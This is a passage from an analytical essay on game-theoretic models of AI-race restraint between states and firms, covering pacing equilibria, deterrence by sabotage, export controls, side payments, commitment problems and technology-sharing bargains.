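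Suppose C is 2. If the leader pauses, the follower can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing. The leader will pause anyway, because it gets 0.51 by pausing while the follower races and 0.45 by racing too. It would much prefer a mutual pause, which gives it 0.88. The follower's racing raises its own payoff by about 0.09 and lowers the leader's by about 0.37, so the two have something to bargain over.

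A lead therefore hurts restraint when C is between 1.6 and 3.6, because two equal states could have kept a pause that a follower will break. When C is between 3.6 and 8.9, a lead helps, because the leader pauses whatever the follower does and the follower's best reply is to pause too, while two equal states would have to trust each other. With these numbers, the trust world disappears once the gap exceeds about 0.13, so whether the AI race is a trust game depends partly on how far apart the rivals are.

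#### What a pause costs the leader

In this model, both states always do better if both pause than if both race, however small C is, because a mutual pause removes the risk without changing either state's chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues describe a pause as a temporary halt in development, but in their formulas one state still wins, usually the leader. In effect, both sides continue at a safe pace and finish in the order they would have anyway.

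The leader would give up much more in a real halt. Suppose nobody wins while the halt lasts, and each side values it at 0.5, halfway between victory and defeat. With a gap of 0.2, the leader expects 0.75 − 0.15C from a mutual race, so it would join the halt only if C were above about 1.7. If it were sure to win by racing while its rival had stopped, it would comply only if C were above about 2.3. The follower, with a 12% chance of winning a race, would gain a great deal from a halt. The model therefore supports pacing that preserves the leader's position more strongly than it supports a moratorium that gives the follower a draw.

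Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. The two states move only once and have the same C. Each state also acts as a single player, whereas an American president facing an election may care less about a danger that arrives after it. The contest ends when one state wins, so the loser's AI never causes a disaster.

### When companies would pace themselves

Companies care about profits and can change how fast they develop AI at any time. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without government intervention. The paper appeared a few weeks after Amodei called for pacing and models something close to his proposal.

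Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold is how capable AI can be without danger, given the state of alignment research and society's institutions. This threshold rises at a speed g, also between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the leading firm stays at or below it. Above it, there is a constant or growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

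A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at a rate β as its rival's does. If the firms' capabilities are A₁ and A₂, the first firm earns e^(αA₁ − βA₂) at each moment. Since α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance together. Each firm discounts future profits at a rate r.

If the two start at the safety threshold and keep pace with it, each can expect 1/(r − g(α − β)) for every unit of current profit. If they race forever, each can expect 1/(r − (α − β) + λ), where λ is the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would reduce the value of the race as much as the actual, changing risk does.

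Two cutoffs decide what happens:

- When λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium.
- When λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- When λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but an unconditional race is not.

The lower cutoff is the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow down to speed g. The upper cutoff is the profit growth a leader gives up by slowing down alone. It is higher because a firm that slows down alone does not benefit from its rival slowing down too.

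#### Why a lone slowdown fails

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case where α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is ½. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. With an effective hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing about 0.345. Both firms would be about 16% better off pacing than racing, yet they can still get stuck in a race.

A leader at the safety threshold, with a rival slightly behind and racing, can slow to the threshold's speed and avoid all risk until the rival catches up. But if the rival then keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety and has to race again. Slowing is then worth 0.3396 to the leader, less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start. If the rival also slowed down once it caught up, the leader's decision to slow would be worth about 0.37, making it better than racing.

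When two firms are tied, one that slows down alone achieves even less. The danger depends only on the more advanced firm's capability, so it grows just as fast if one firm races as if both do.

#### The threat of going back to a race

The retaliation strategy from the RAND model, which game theorists call a grim trigger, can sustain pacing here too. A firm that breaks away starts a permanent race, which lowers its expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.345, so neither firm has a reason to break away if its rival would notice soon enough.

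The threat must also be credible, which means that racing must be a firm's best response once the other firm has started racing. Fudenberg and Koh show that this holds if the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff. Above that cutoff, a leading firm would do better to slow down for a while than to carry out the threat, but pacing remains an equilibrium there even without the threat.

Firms cannot sustain pacing when the danger is small. By racing, a firm that is level with its rival guarantees itself at least the value of a mutual race, whatever the rival does. If the effective hazard were 0.3, that value would be about 0.43, more than the 0.40 from pacing. Both firms would then prefer a race, so the threat of one would not deter them. The participation and compliance conditions from the first section would both fail. If the firms also discount the future heavily enough, every equilibrium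 that starts from a tie at the safety threshold is a permanent race.

The lower cutoff may be high for AI companies because their revenue can grow very quickly. If racing would raise both firms' profits by 40% a year and pacing would halve that growth, the effective hazard would have to exceed roughly 20% a year before they preferred pacing. The formula assumes that growth continues forever, so it overstates the obstacle if rapid growth is temporary. The firms in the model also lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about the harm to everyone else.

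Faster safety work reduces what a firm gives up by holding back. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example lowers the cutoffs from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4, so a smaller danger may be enough to restrain the firms. Patience can also help, because a patient firm gives more weight to the greater dangers that come later in a race.

Firms also race if AI is already too far beyond the safety threshold, because they would lose more than they gain by waiting for safety to catch up. If the hazard above the threshold is constant at 0.9 and the other numbers are unchanged, two firms that are level would wait for at most about 0.12 units of time. That is a little under four years if they discount future profits at 10% a year. If safety work takes as long as Lifland expects, profit alone may not hold companies back for long enough.

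### How much trust is enough

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor also paused. "I think so," he replied. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange, which is what one would expect from two players in a trust game.

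In that paper, a firm that stops developing stops for good, and its rival finds out only after a delay. Each firm also suspects that its rival may not be rational but a type that never stops, whatever the danger. In one example, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, racing forever is worth about 1.2, and news of a stop takes two units of time to arrive on average. The outcome then depends on how likely each firm thinks its rival is to be rational. Below about 9%, they always race until disaster. Between 9% and 17%, they may stop at once or race to the end, depending on what they expect of each other. Above 17%, a firm does better by stopping first than by racing forever, even though it can't be sure that its rival will follow.

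These percentages are low because the race in the example is nearly suicidal, with disaster arriving after one unit of time on average. With a C of 2, two states in Roussel and colleagues' model needed 79% confidence. Public statements like those of Hassabis and Amodei can't provide much of that confidence by themselves, because an executive who meant to keep racing would also want competitors to believe a pause was possible.

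## The case that restraint must be forced by threats or by a commanding lead

Rivals who don't trust each other enough to hold back can still make racing less rewarding. A government can threaten to wreck any foreign project that gets too far ahead, or it can keep its rival short of advanced chips so that the rival would lose a race. Either policy leaves the rival worse off without an agreement, so it may come to prefer a safety regime it would once have refused. Threats could also restrain a government that isn't afraid of AI, which the argument from shared danger can't do.

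### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which a nuclear attack by either superpower would have led to its own destruction. The three expect states to see a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat to their survival and disable the project before it is finished. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* presents this as the likely default once governments understand the stakes, and urges Washington to make its own threat clear.

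Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists the attacks a state might make, from the mildest to the most extreme:

1. Cyberattacks on training runs and data centres.
2. Sabotage that is hard to trace, such as hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables.
3. Frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers.
4. Conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid.
5. Tactical nuclear strikes on the same targets.
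6. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would wreck electronics across a continent.

States are much more likely to use the methods at the top of this list. Hendrycks and colleagues treat physical attacks as a last resort, after covert sabotage and open cyberattacks.

How reliable sabotage must be to deter racing depends on how far it sets the racer back. In the first section's example, where a mutual race had a 20% chance of disaster, a lone racer expected 95.2 and mutual restraint was worth 68.6. If successful sabotage left the racer with the loser's 40, a 48% chance of success would be enough to make racing no better than restraint. If sabotage only slowed the racer enough to produce an even race, worth 64, it would have to work more than 85% of the time.

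The threat also has to be believable. In the same example, a state that holds back while its rival races has an expected payoff of only 32.3. Suppose sabotage would restore mutual restraint unless it started a war. If the state values war at 0, the same as an AI disaster, it should attack whenever the risk of war is below 53%. If it values nuclear war at −500, it should attack only when that risk is below about 6%. A cyberattack might meet that standard, but a missile strike on American or Chinese soil probably wouldn't. However, the attacks a state would be most willing to make are also the least likely to stop a determined rival.

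Each side therefore needs information about the other. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that a state can't sabotage progress it hasn't noticed. The racing state has to believe that continuing will bring an attack, and have some confidence that stopping will prevent one. Delaney thinks China would probably notice an American surge in AI that took months or years, but a sudden breakthrough in algorithms could surprise it. Even good spies might not be able to tell Beijing what a new system would let the United States do.

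Delaney puts the chance that this kind of deterrence will slow AI by at least six months at about 25%. That figure is the product of three guesses: a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it will then attack effectively enough to cause such a delay, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. One researcher's guesses don't settle much, but these give little support for treating deterrence as the default outcome. Delaney treats the question of whether the standoff would last for the years or decades that safe development might need separately.

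### Red lines, hidden projects and accidental war

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI progress is gradual. The United States could keep adding computing power in small steps and never give China an obvious moment to respond. Delaney offers two answers, drawing on a literature that includes Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to critics. The first is that uncertainty can deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet it is more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. The second is that a state can start with minor sabotage to show its rival what it won't tolerate. These are good answers for a slow build-up, but if the decisive stage lasts a few weeks, there may be no time for a series of warnings.

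A racing country could also move its work underground or spread it over many sites. Delaney replies that computing power is currently very centralised and that protecting it would take time and money, which might let a rival catch up. The saboteur could also plant malicious code, or merely claim to have done it, leaving the racing country unable to trust its own AI for military work. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI may greatly improve both surveillance and cyber defence. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, deterrence would depend entirely on missiles, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

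One of Delaney's suggestions for people who favour deterrence by sabotage is that AI projects stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into each other's projects and disrupt them without bombing them. This would be a strange thing to ask of an AI company, because security weak enough for a foreign government to sabotage a model is probably also weak enough for it to steal the model.

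The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war that neither side wants. AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that the victim may think an attack is bigger than the attacker intended. Delaney again relies on gradual escalation, which leaves time to negotiate, and suggests building data centres in remote places so that attacks kill fewer people. A state frightened enough to attack should also be willing to limit its own AI in return, which gives its rival a reason to settle. Katzke and Futerman gave the same danger of war as a reason not to race. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, want governments to prepare for such attacks and make the threat of them more credible, so their policy does a lot of harm if it fails.

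The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that deterrence will fail because states regard certain defeat as worse than a high risk of shared catastrophe. This is a good objection to relying on shared danger, but a weaker one to relying on sabotage, which prevents a state from winning. A state that dreads defeat will also accept a greater risk of war to stop a rival from winning, so its threats are more believable and war is more likely.

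*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) favors making the United States resilient enough to withstand a rival's AI. The strategy doesn't aim to slow AI, but a country that expects to survive coming second has less reason to attack the leader and, as the RAND model showed, less reason to race.

### A treaty with the threat built in

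*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, makes the threat of destruction part of a treaty. The group calls its proposal Plan A and presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent an AI-driven explosion in AI research. This delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and both countries keep building data centres in the meantime.

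*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a deal between the United States and China that is meant to be enforced by "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips stop working unless China keeps sending them encrypted messages. China puts its data centres in Canada, and its chips need messages from the United States. If one country breaks the deal, the other destroys the violator's data centres and stops sending the messages. The stated aim is to make progress reversible, so that if the deal collapses, neither side keeps the computing power it built under it.

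An agreement of this kind addresses several objections to sabotage. The treaty defines the red line, the targets are deliberately left exposed, and destroying them doesn't require attacking the other country's homeland. Hidden projects remain possible. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the scenario, reports the group's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

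Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* accepts the plan's basic logic but doubts that the threat would keep working. Under the plan, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an explosion in AI research about five times as fast. An explosion that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040. A country that needed several days to detect cheating and decide how to respond might already have lost.

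Forethought worries most that the victim would choose not to retaliate. If the United States cheated and China destroyed its data centres, the United States would destroy China's, and it might already have copied its best models elsewhere. Each country would also keep some chips in storage beyond the other's reach, in proportion to what it had before the deal. With only those chips left, China would go from roughly half as much computing power as the United States to a tenth as much. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, and it would lose its own in return. By then, these would make up most of both economies.

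Plan A works only if each side is willing to strike first against a rival that has broken a rule but hasn't attacked anyone, whereas nuclear deterrence only has to persuade each side not to strike first. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy most of two economies. Forethought's other suggestion, to hold back chip production and let software improve slowly, seems much better, because a cheater would have less computing power to exploit.

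*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes the stalemate in detail but contains almost nothing about how the two countries would make decisions. They would have to agree repeatedly on how capable AI would be allowed to become, and a threat to destroy everything is of little use in settling a minor dispute.

### Negotiating from ahead

Export controls are a slower and less violent form of pressure. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. He also called for a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, which lets Chinese companies use chips without importing them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In November, he still favoured "holding the line on export controls" during any talks with China. The reasoning is that democracies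 can safely slow down only if authoritarian states can't overtake them. Anthropic likewise treats computing power as the most important ingredient of frontier AI and credits export controls with protecting the democracies' lead in it.

There is decent evidence that the controls hurt China's AI industry. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that China's best AI chips were falling further behind America's. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes executives at Tencent and DeepSeek who called the chip shortage their most serious problem. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results.

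But a policy can hurt a rival without giving it a reason to sign an agreement. In the first section's example, suppose controls cut one side's chance of winning the race from 50% to 20%. The table shows what each side can then expect from racing and from several agreements.

| Situation | Follower's chance of winning | Leader expects | Follower expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race without controls | 50% | 64 | 64 |
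| Race under controls | 20% | 83.2 | 44.8 |
| Mutual restraint, controls stay | 20% | 92.1 | 45.1 |
| Mutual restraint, follower gains some ground | 25% | 88.2 | 49 |
| Mutual restraint on equal terms | 50% | 68.6 | 68.6 |

If the controls stay in full, the follower gains only 0.3 by joining, compared with 4.6 when the sides were equal. Controls that apply whether or not China signs worsen its position inside the regime as well as outside. Safety is also worth less to a country that expects to lose, while restraint lowers its payoff just as much. If restraint lowered each payoff by 10.3 instead of 10, the follower would refuse to join.

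Controls work as leverage only if the follower expects to do better by agreeing. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to secure a mutual slowdown by threatening to throttle trade. This makes more sense as a bargaining strategy than Amodei's version, which asks China to cooperate while it stays behind. Amodei's version may still be the better policy for someone who mainly wants to protect the American lead and regards an agreement as a bonus.

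With these numbers, both sides gain from any agreement that gives the follower between about a 20% and a 31% chance of winning. An equal deal would leave the leader 14.6 worse off than racing. Plan A nevertheless offers China a nearly equal deal, and the blog post on Plan A gives this as a reason for China to agree. In the example, the leader should accept an equal deal only if it believes the chance of disaster in a mutual race is above 34%. Plan A assumes that several alarming incidents have convinced Washington of the danger by the time of the deal.

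A commanding lead can also help keep the follower compliant. The follower would keep to the deal that gives it a 25% chance of winning if secret racing gave it less than about a 22% chance. The leader would be under no such pressure, because its payoff is 88.2 from that deal and would be 98.6 from racing alone with a 95% chance of victory. China would need some other way to hold the United States to its promises, which may be one reason Beijing called Amodei's plan a Cold War script.

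China also has to believe that the controls will stay if it refuses and loosen if it agrees. American policy gives it little reason to believe either. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) described Senate Democrats pressing Trump over his dealings with Xi in September. In December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice between trading the controls away and enforcing them firmly, and predicted something in between. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* suggests that the controls rest on the doubtful idea that whoever reaches AGI first wins everything. If so, the threat of coming second is weaker than American policymakers suppose.

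### When followers gamble

Pushing a rival further behind could also make it reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to be first to use a powerful technology. Each state's technical knowledge grows partly by chance, so the follower may catch up. In every period, a state can wait and learn more, use a safer but less capable version now, or use the most capable version it can build. A more capable version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

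The effect of a gap depends on how hostile the states are and how far behind the follower is. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is so far behind that cutting corners would hardly help, the follower waits and the shared danger is lower than in a close race. But a hostile follower that is only somewhat behind will cut corners to win, and the danger falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the finish. A runner level with the leader can win honestly and one far behind gives up, but one slightly behind may be able to win only by cheating.

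A simple calculation shows why the middle position is the worst. Take the payoffs from Armstrong and colleagues' model: 1 for the follower's own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for its rival's success, where the enmity e is at most 1. Playing safe gives the follower a chance y of winning. Cutting corners raises that chance to x, but if the follower then wins, its system causes a disaster with probability f. Cutting corners pays if

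e(x − y) > fx.

The left side is the benefit of preventing some of the rival's victories, and the right side is the added risk of disaster. With some invented numbers:

| Follower's position | Wins by playing safe (y) | Wins by cutting corners (x) | Disaster if it wins that way (f) | Enmity needed to cut corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 50% | 60% | 20% | Above 1.2, so never |
| Somewhat behind | 10% | 40% | 30% | Above 0.4 |
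| Far behind | 1% | 5% | 90% | Above 1.1, so never |

Export controls that moved the follower from level to somewhat behind would create a 12% chance of disaster (40% × 30%) if e was above 0.4. Controls that left it far behind would remove that danger. Similarly, in Roussel and colleagues' model, a moderate lead caused the leader to pause and the follower to race. These results are a problem for Amodei's policy because Chinese developers are close enough to gamble. Export controls may also increase enmity, which never makes the race safer in Stafford and colleagues' model.

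They also find that safer technology can increase the danger, because it encourages states to use more powerful versions than they otherwise would. This is less of a problem when enmity is high, since hostile states are already inclined to take the risk. Sharing safety research with a bitter rival may therefore do more good than sharing it with a friendlier one.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some experimental evidence on how people behave when they fall behind. Participants raced in pairs for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A player who won or tied risked a setback,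 and this risk rose with their own share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. Neither hypothesis the researchers registered in advance was supported. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The results about falling behind come from later exploratory analyses.

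The most reliable of these results is that players copied each other. In the fullest analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so (a coefficient of 0.607, p = 0.002). When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (−0.296, p = 0.048), but this result was no longer statistically significant when Fernández Domingos and Han left out each player's first move (−0.238, p = 0.113). The effect of a lead also depended on the player's own last choice, and the estimates imply that a lead made players who had just chosen Unsafe slightly more likely to choose it again.

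The title therefore overstates the results. The setbacks in the game also hurt only the player who took the risk, unlike an AI disaster, and the gaps between players came from their own choices rather than from anything like export controls. The experiment weakly supports the idea that players who are behind gamble, and it better supports the idea that one player's restraint encourages restraint in others. The second finding is more useful for building trust than for staying ahead.

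### Agreement under threat

A regime accepted under threat may not be a mutual gain, even if both sides prefer it to the threatened outcome. A robbery victim who hands over a wallet is also better off than if the robber had fired. In the export-control example, the agreement that gives the follower a 25% chance of winning is worth 49 to the follower and 88.2 to the leader. In a race under controls, they expect 44.8 and 83.2, so the agreement is a Pareto improvement on the threatened outcome. Compared with the 64 that each expected before the controls, though, the follower loses 15 and the leader gains 24.2.

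The threatened outcome determines whether the follower signs. The earlier baseline affects how long it stays, because the follower may be able to return to that position when the threat weakens. If better Chinese chips raised the follower's chance of winning an open race from 20% to just 27%, it would do better to leave the agreement. The agreement would also give China a strong reason to build those chips, and its terms would look worse to Beijing as the chips improved. An agreement obtained through export controls would need regular renegotiation, or terms generous enough that China still preferred them after catching up.

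Threats of sabotage can be fairer when they only help rivals keep an agreement they already wanted. The two equal rivals in the first section preferred mutual restraint to a mutual race even without any threat, so both gain from a threat against cheaters, whichever baseline is used.

If a government prefers a race because it puts the chance of disaster at only 5%, a believable threat of sabotage forces it into an agreement it considers a loss. If the true chance is 20%, the threat has made it better off. But it won't see it that way, and will probably spend the years of restraint moving its data centres underground and improving its defences. The threat then has to grow more severe to have the same effect, unless the government comes to share its rival's view of the danger.

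The side making the threat can also lose interest. Forethought points out that presidents change, that public support for a slowdown may fade, and that Nvidia has already persuaded Washington to remove controls on its chips. A threat to destroy most of the economy would face far more opposition than those controls did.

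## The case that restraint must be paid for

A safety regime can be very good for the leader in an AI race and almost worthless to the follower. The leader can threaten a follower that refuses to join, or it can share some of its gains. People who favour sharing expect the terms of the deal to cause at least as much trouble as the danger itself. A side payment can persuade the follower to join, but only if the follower believes the leader will still pay after pulling further ahead.

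### What a payment can buy

In the last section's example of unequal rivals, export controls gave the leader an 80% chance of winning a race. The same figures apply whatever the source of the lead, and the table adds a side payment to them.

| Arrangement | Leader expects | Follower expects |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 83.2 | 44.8 |
| Restraint with equal chances of winning | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| Restraint that preserves the lead | 92.1 | 45.1 |
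| The same, with a payment of 4.3 to the follower | 87.8 | 49.4 |

As before, the leader would refuse equal terms, and the follower gains only 0.3 if the regime preserves the lead. But the two sides together expect 137.2 from any of these regimes and 128 from a race, so a regime would give them 9.2 more to share.

The last row is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. It picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. The regime that preserves the lead gives the leader a gain of about 8.9 and the follower about 0.3, for a product of 2.5. If the sides can transfer value one for one, the product is highest, at about 21, when they split the total gain of 9.2 equally and get 4.6 each. To reach that split, the leader could transfer 4.3 to the follower or accept rules that raised the follower's chance of winning from 20% to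 about 25.5%.

Nash showed that this is the only solution that meets four requirements. The deal must waste nothing, treat identical parties identically, not depend on the units in which each side measures its payoffs, and stay the same if the parties lose options they wouldn't have chosen. These requirements don't make the result fair in the ordinary sense, and the follower gets much less than the leader because it would do worse in a race. If the follower could raise its chance of winning an open race to 30% before the talks, its share would rise from 49.4 to 55.8. The prospect of a deal can therefore give both sides a reason to race harder until they sign.

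Payments matter more when restraint costs more. If restraint cost each side 12, the follower would expect 43.1 from the regime that preserves the lead and would rather race. The leader could persuade it to join with a payment of at least 1.7, and would be willing to pay up to 7. If restraint cost more than about 14.7, the limit from the first section, no payment could help.

A payment can also persuade a government that isn't much afraid of AI to join. If the follower thinks a race has only a 5% chance of ending in disaster, it expects 53.2 from racing and would need a payment of 8.1 to join. The leader, which still puts the chance at 20%, gains 8.9 from the regime and can just afford that. Paying a sceptical leader is much harder. A leader that put the chance at 5% would need about 6.7. A follower that gains only 0.3 from the regime couldn't pay that, but one that put the chance at 50% would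 gain 17 and could, perhaps with trade concessions. If Trump's dismissals of the danger are sincere, the United States is both the leader and the country that most needs persuading.

Two sides that both want a deal may still disagree about which deal is reasonable. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, compares this to two people who want to go to a concert together, when one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If each insists, they go to different concerts. Torges is mainly worried about AI systems that bargain with each other using different standards of fairness, but governments can fail in the same way. If China accepted only equal terms and the United States accepted only terms that preserved its whole lead, they would race, and each would end up 4.6 worse off than under Nash's division.

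### Promises the leader will want to break

Suppose the follower stops developing frontier AI in return for regular payments. After a year, it has fallen so far behind that its chance of winning a new race is 5% instead of 20%. A race would now be worth 92.8 to the leader, more than the 87.8 it expects from the deal, so it stops paying. Racing is now worth only 35.2 to the follower. If the follower expects this, it will race at the start, when racing is worth 44.8 to it.

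This is a commitment problem, and it can arise even when both sides are well informed and neither is unusually greedy. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) shows how it can lead to a war that both sides would give something up to avoid. This can happen when one state is getting stronger and the other knows it. The rising state will be able to demand more as it grows stronger, and nobody can hold it to an earlier promise to demand less.

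Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 a year, and each values a year at 90% of the one before, so the whole future is worth 10. The winner of a war would take everything. The declining state would have a 50% chance of winning a war this year and a 20% chance from next year on, and fighting would cost it 1. If it fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most the whole 1 this year. From next year, the rising state has no reason to offer more than the declining state could get by fighting then, which is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, or 0.9 in today's terms. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9, so the declining state attacks. A permanent equal split would have been worth 5 to each, but the rising state couldn't credibly promise to keep to it.

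In general, the declining state attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the value of next year relative to this one. A large, fast shift in power makes an attack more likely. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this argument to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it.

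One remedy is for the rising state to give away some of its new strength. Fearon points out that when European powers gained territory, they were once expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, which reduced the rivals' reason to attack. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists technology sharing among the rewards that could make a rival prefer the status quo to attacking an AI project.

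But a payment that adds to the follower's power creates the opposite problem. In 1939, Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. A leader who pays in advanced chips has the same worry as the Finns. Fearon notes that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession would change the balance of power sharply. Chips are easier to divide than strategic islands, which is a good reason to pay in small instalments.

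### Holding out for better terms

The longer a deal lasts, the more its terms matter. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models two states that first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, then deter cheating with the grim trigger described earlier, in which any detected violation ends cooperation for good.

A state will keep to a deal if

rΔ ≤ ln((a + c)/(a − z)),

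where z is what the deal gives it each year, a is what it gets each year from undetected cheating, and c is its yearly loss once cooperation ends. Δ is the detection lag in years, and r is the rate at which it discounts the future. Suppose a is 1.5, c is 0.5, and r is 100% a year because the states expect AI to overturn the situation soon. If the two sides split a yearly benefit of 1 equally, the deal holds as long as each can detect cheating within about eight months. If one side gets only 0.2, its rival has to catch it within about five. Generous terms can therefore help with compliance as well as participation, because a side with a bad deal has less to lose by breaking it.

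If the states care more about the future, a deal is easier to enforce but may be harder to reach, because each side can refuse to sign and hope the other gives in. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 1 a year, the worse deal is worth 0, and each side loses 5 a year without a deal. With a discount rate of 10%, the average delay is one year in the least efficient equilibrium. At 5% it is two years, because the better terms are worth more in the long run and waiting hurts less. At 100% it would be about five weeks. Rivals who expect the AI race to end soon may therefore settle quickly, but on a deal they will find hard to enforce.

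A greater danger should also shorten the delay if both sides recognise it. At a 10% discount rate, doubling the yearly cost of having no deal from 5 to 10 cuts the average delay from a year to six months. Tingley has since found that repeated interaction can make outcomes less efficient.

The result partly depends on the assumption that only two deals are possible. Standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement if the states can propose any compromise and each knows exactly what the other would accept. In practice, they don't know this, and a state may delay agreement to prove that it can hold out.

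Fearon thinks this explains much of the early Cold War better than a fear of cheating does. In 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet bloc couldn't match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished." AI could produce a similar standoff. American officials who think export controls will widen their lead have a reason to wait, and so do Chinese officials who think their own chips will soon catch up. At least one side will be wrong, but the race will continue until they find out which.

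### Paying in technology

Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, who helped develop the last section's model of gambling followers, propose a way to make the leader's promise more believable. In *The IAEA Solution*, the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Because the shared knowledge keeps the follower capable of racing, the leader knows that the follower can return to the race if the sharing stops.

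When the rewards of coming first are high, such a bargain works only if the gap between the leader and the follower is neither too large nor too small. To see why in the running example, suppose the follower gives up the race, so the leader is certain to win unless there is a disaster. With restraint, the leader expects 107.8 and the follower 29.4. The leader then shares technology that is worth 20 to the follower and lowers the leader's payoff by 20 through lost advantage, which brings them to Nash's 87.8 and 49.4.

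| Follower's chance in a race | Leader expects from racing | Follower expects from racing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.8 | 35.2 | The leader refuses to share |
| 20% | 83.2 | 44.8 | Both keep the bargain |
| 35% | 73.6 | 54.4 | The follower prefers to race |

Both sides keep this bargain if the follower's chance of winning a race is between about 13% and 27%. Below that range, the follower is too weak for the package to be worth it to the leader. Above it, a package of this size isn't enough to make the follower give up racing.

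Money would produce the same payoffs at the start, but the follower would move from the second row to the first as it fell behind. The leader could then pay it less, and a follower that expected this wouldn't stop racing. Shared technology can keep the follower at about 20%, so the leader still has a reason to compensate it next year. *The IAEA Solution* also finds that neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly.

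#### The nuclear precedent

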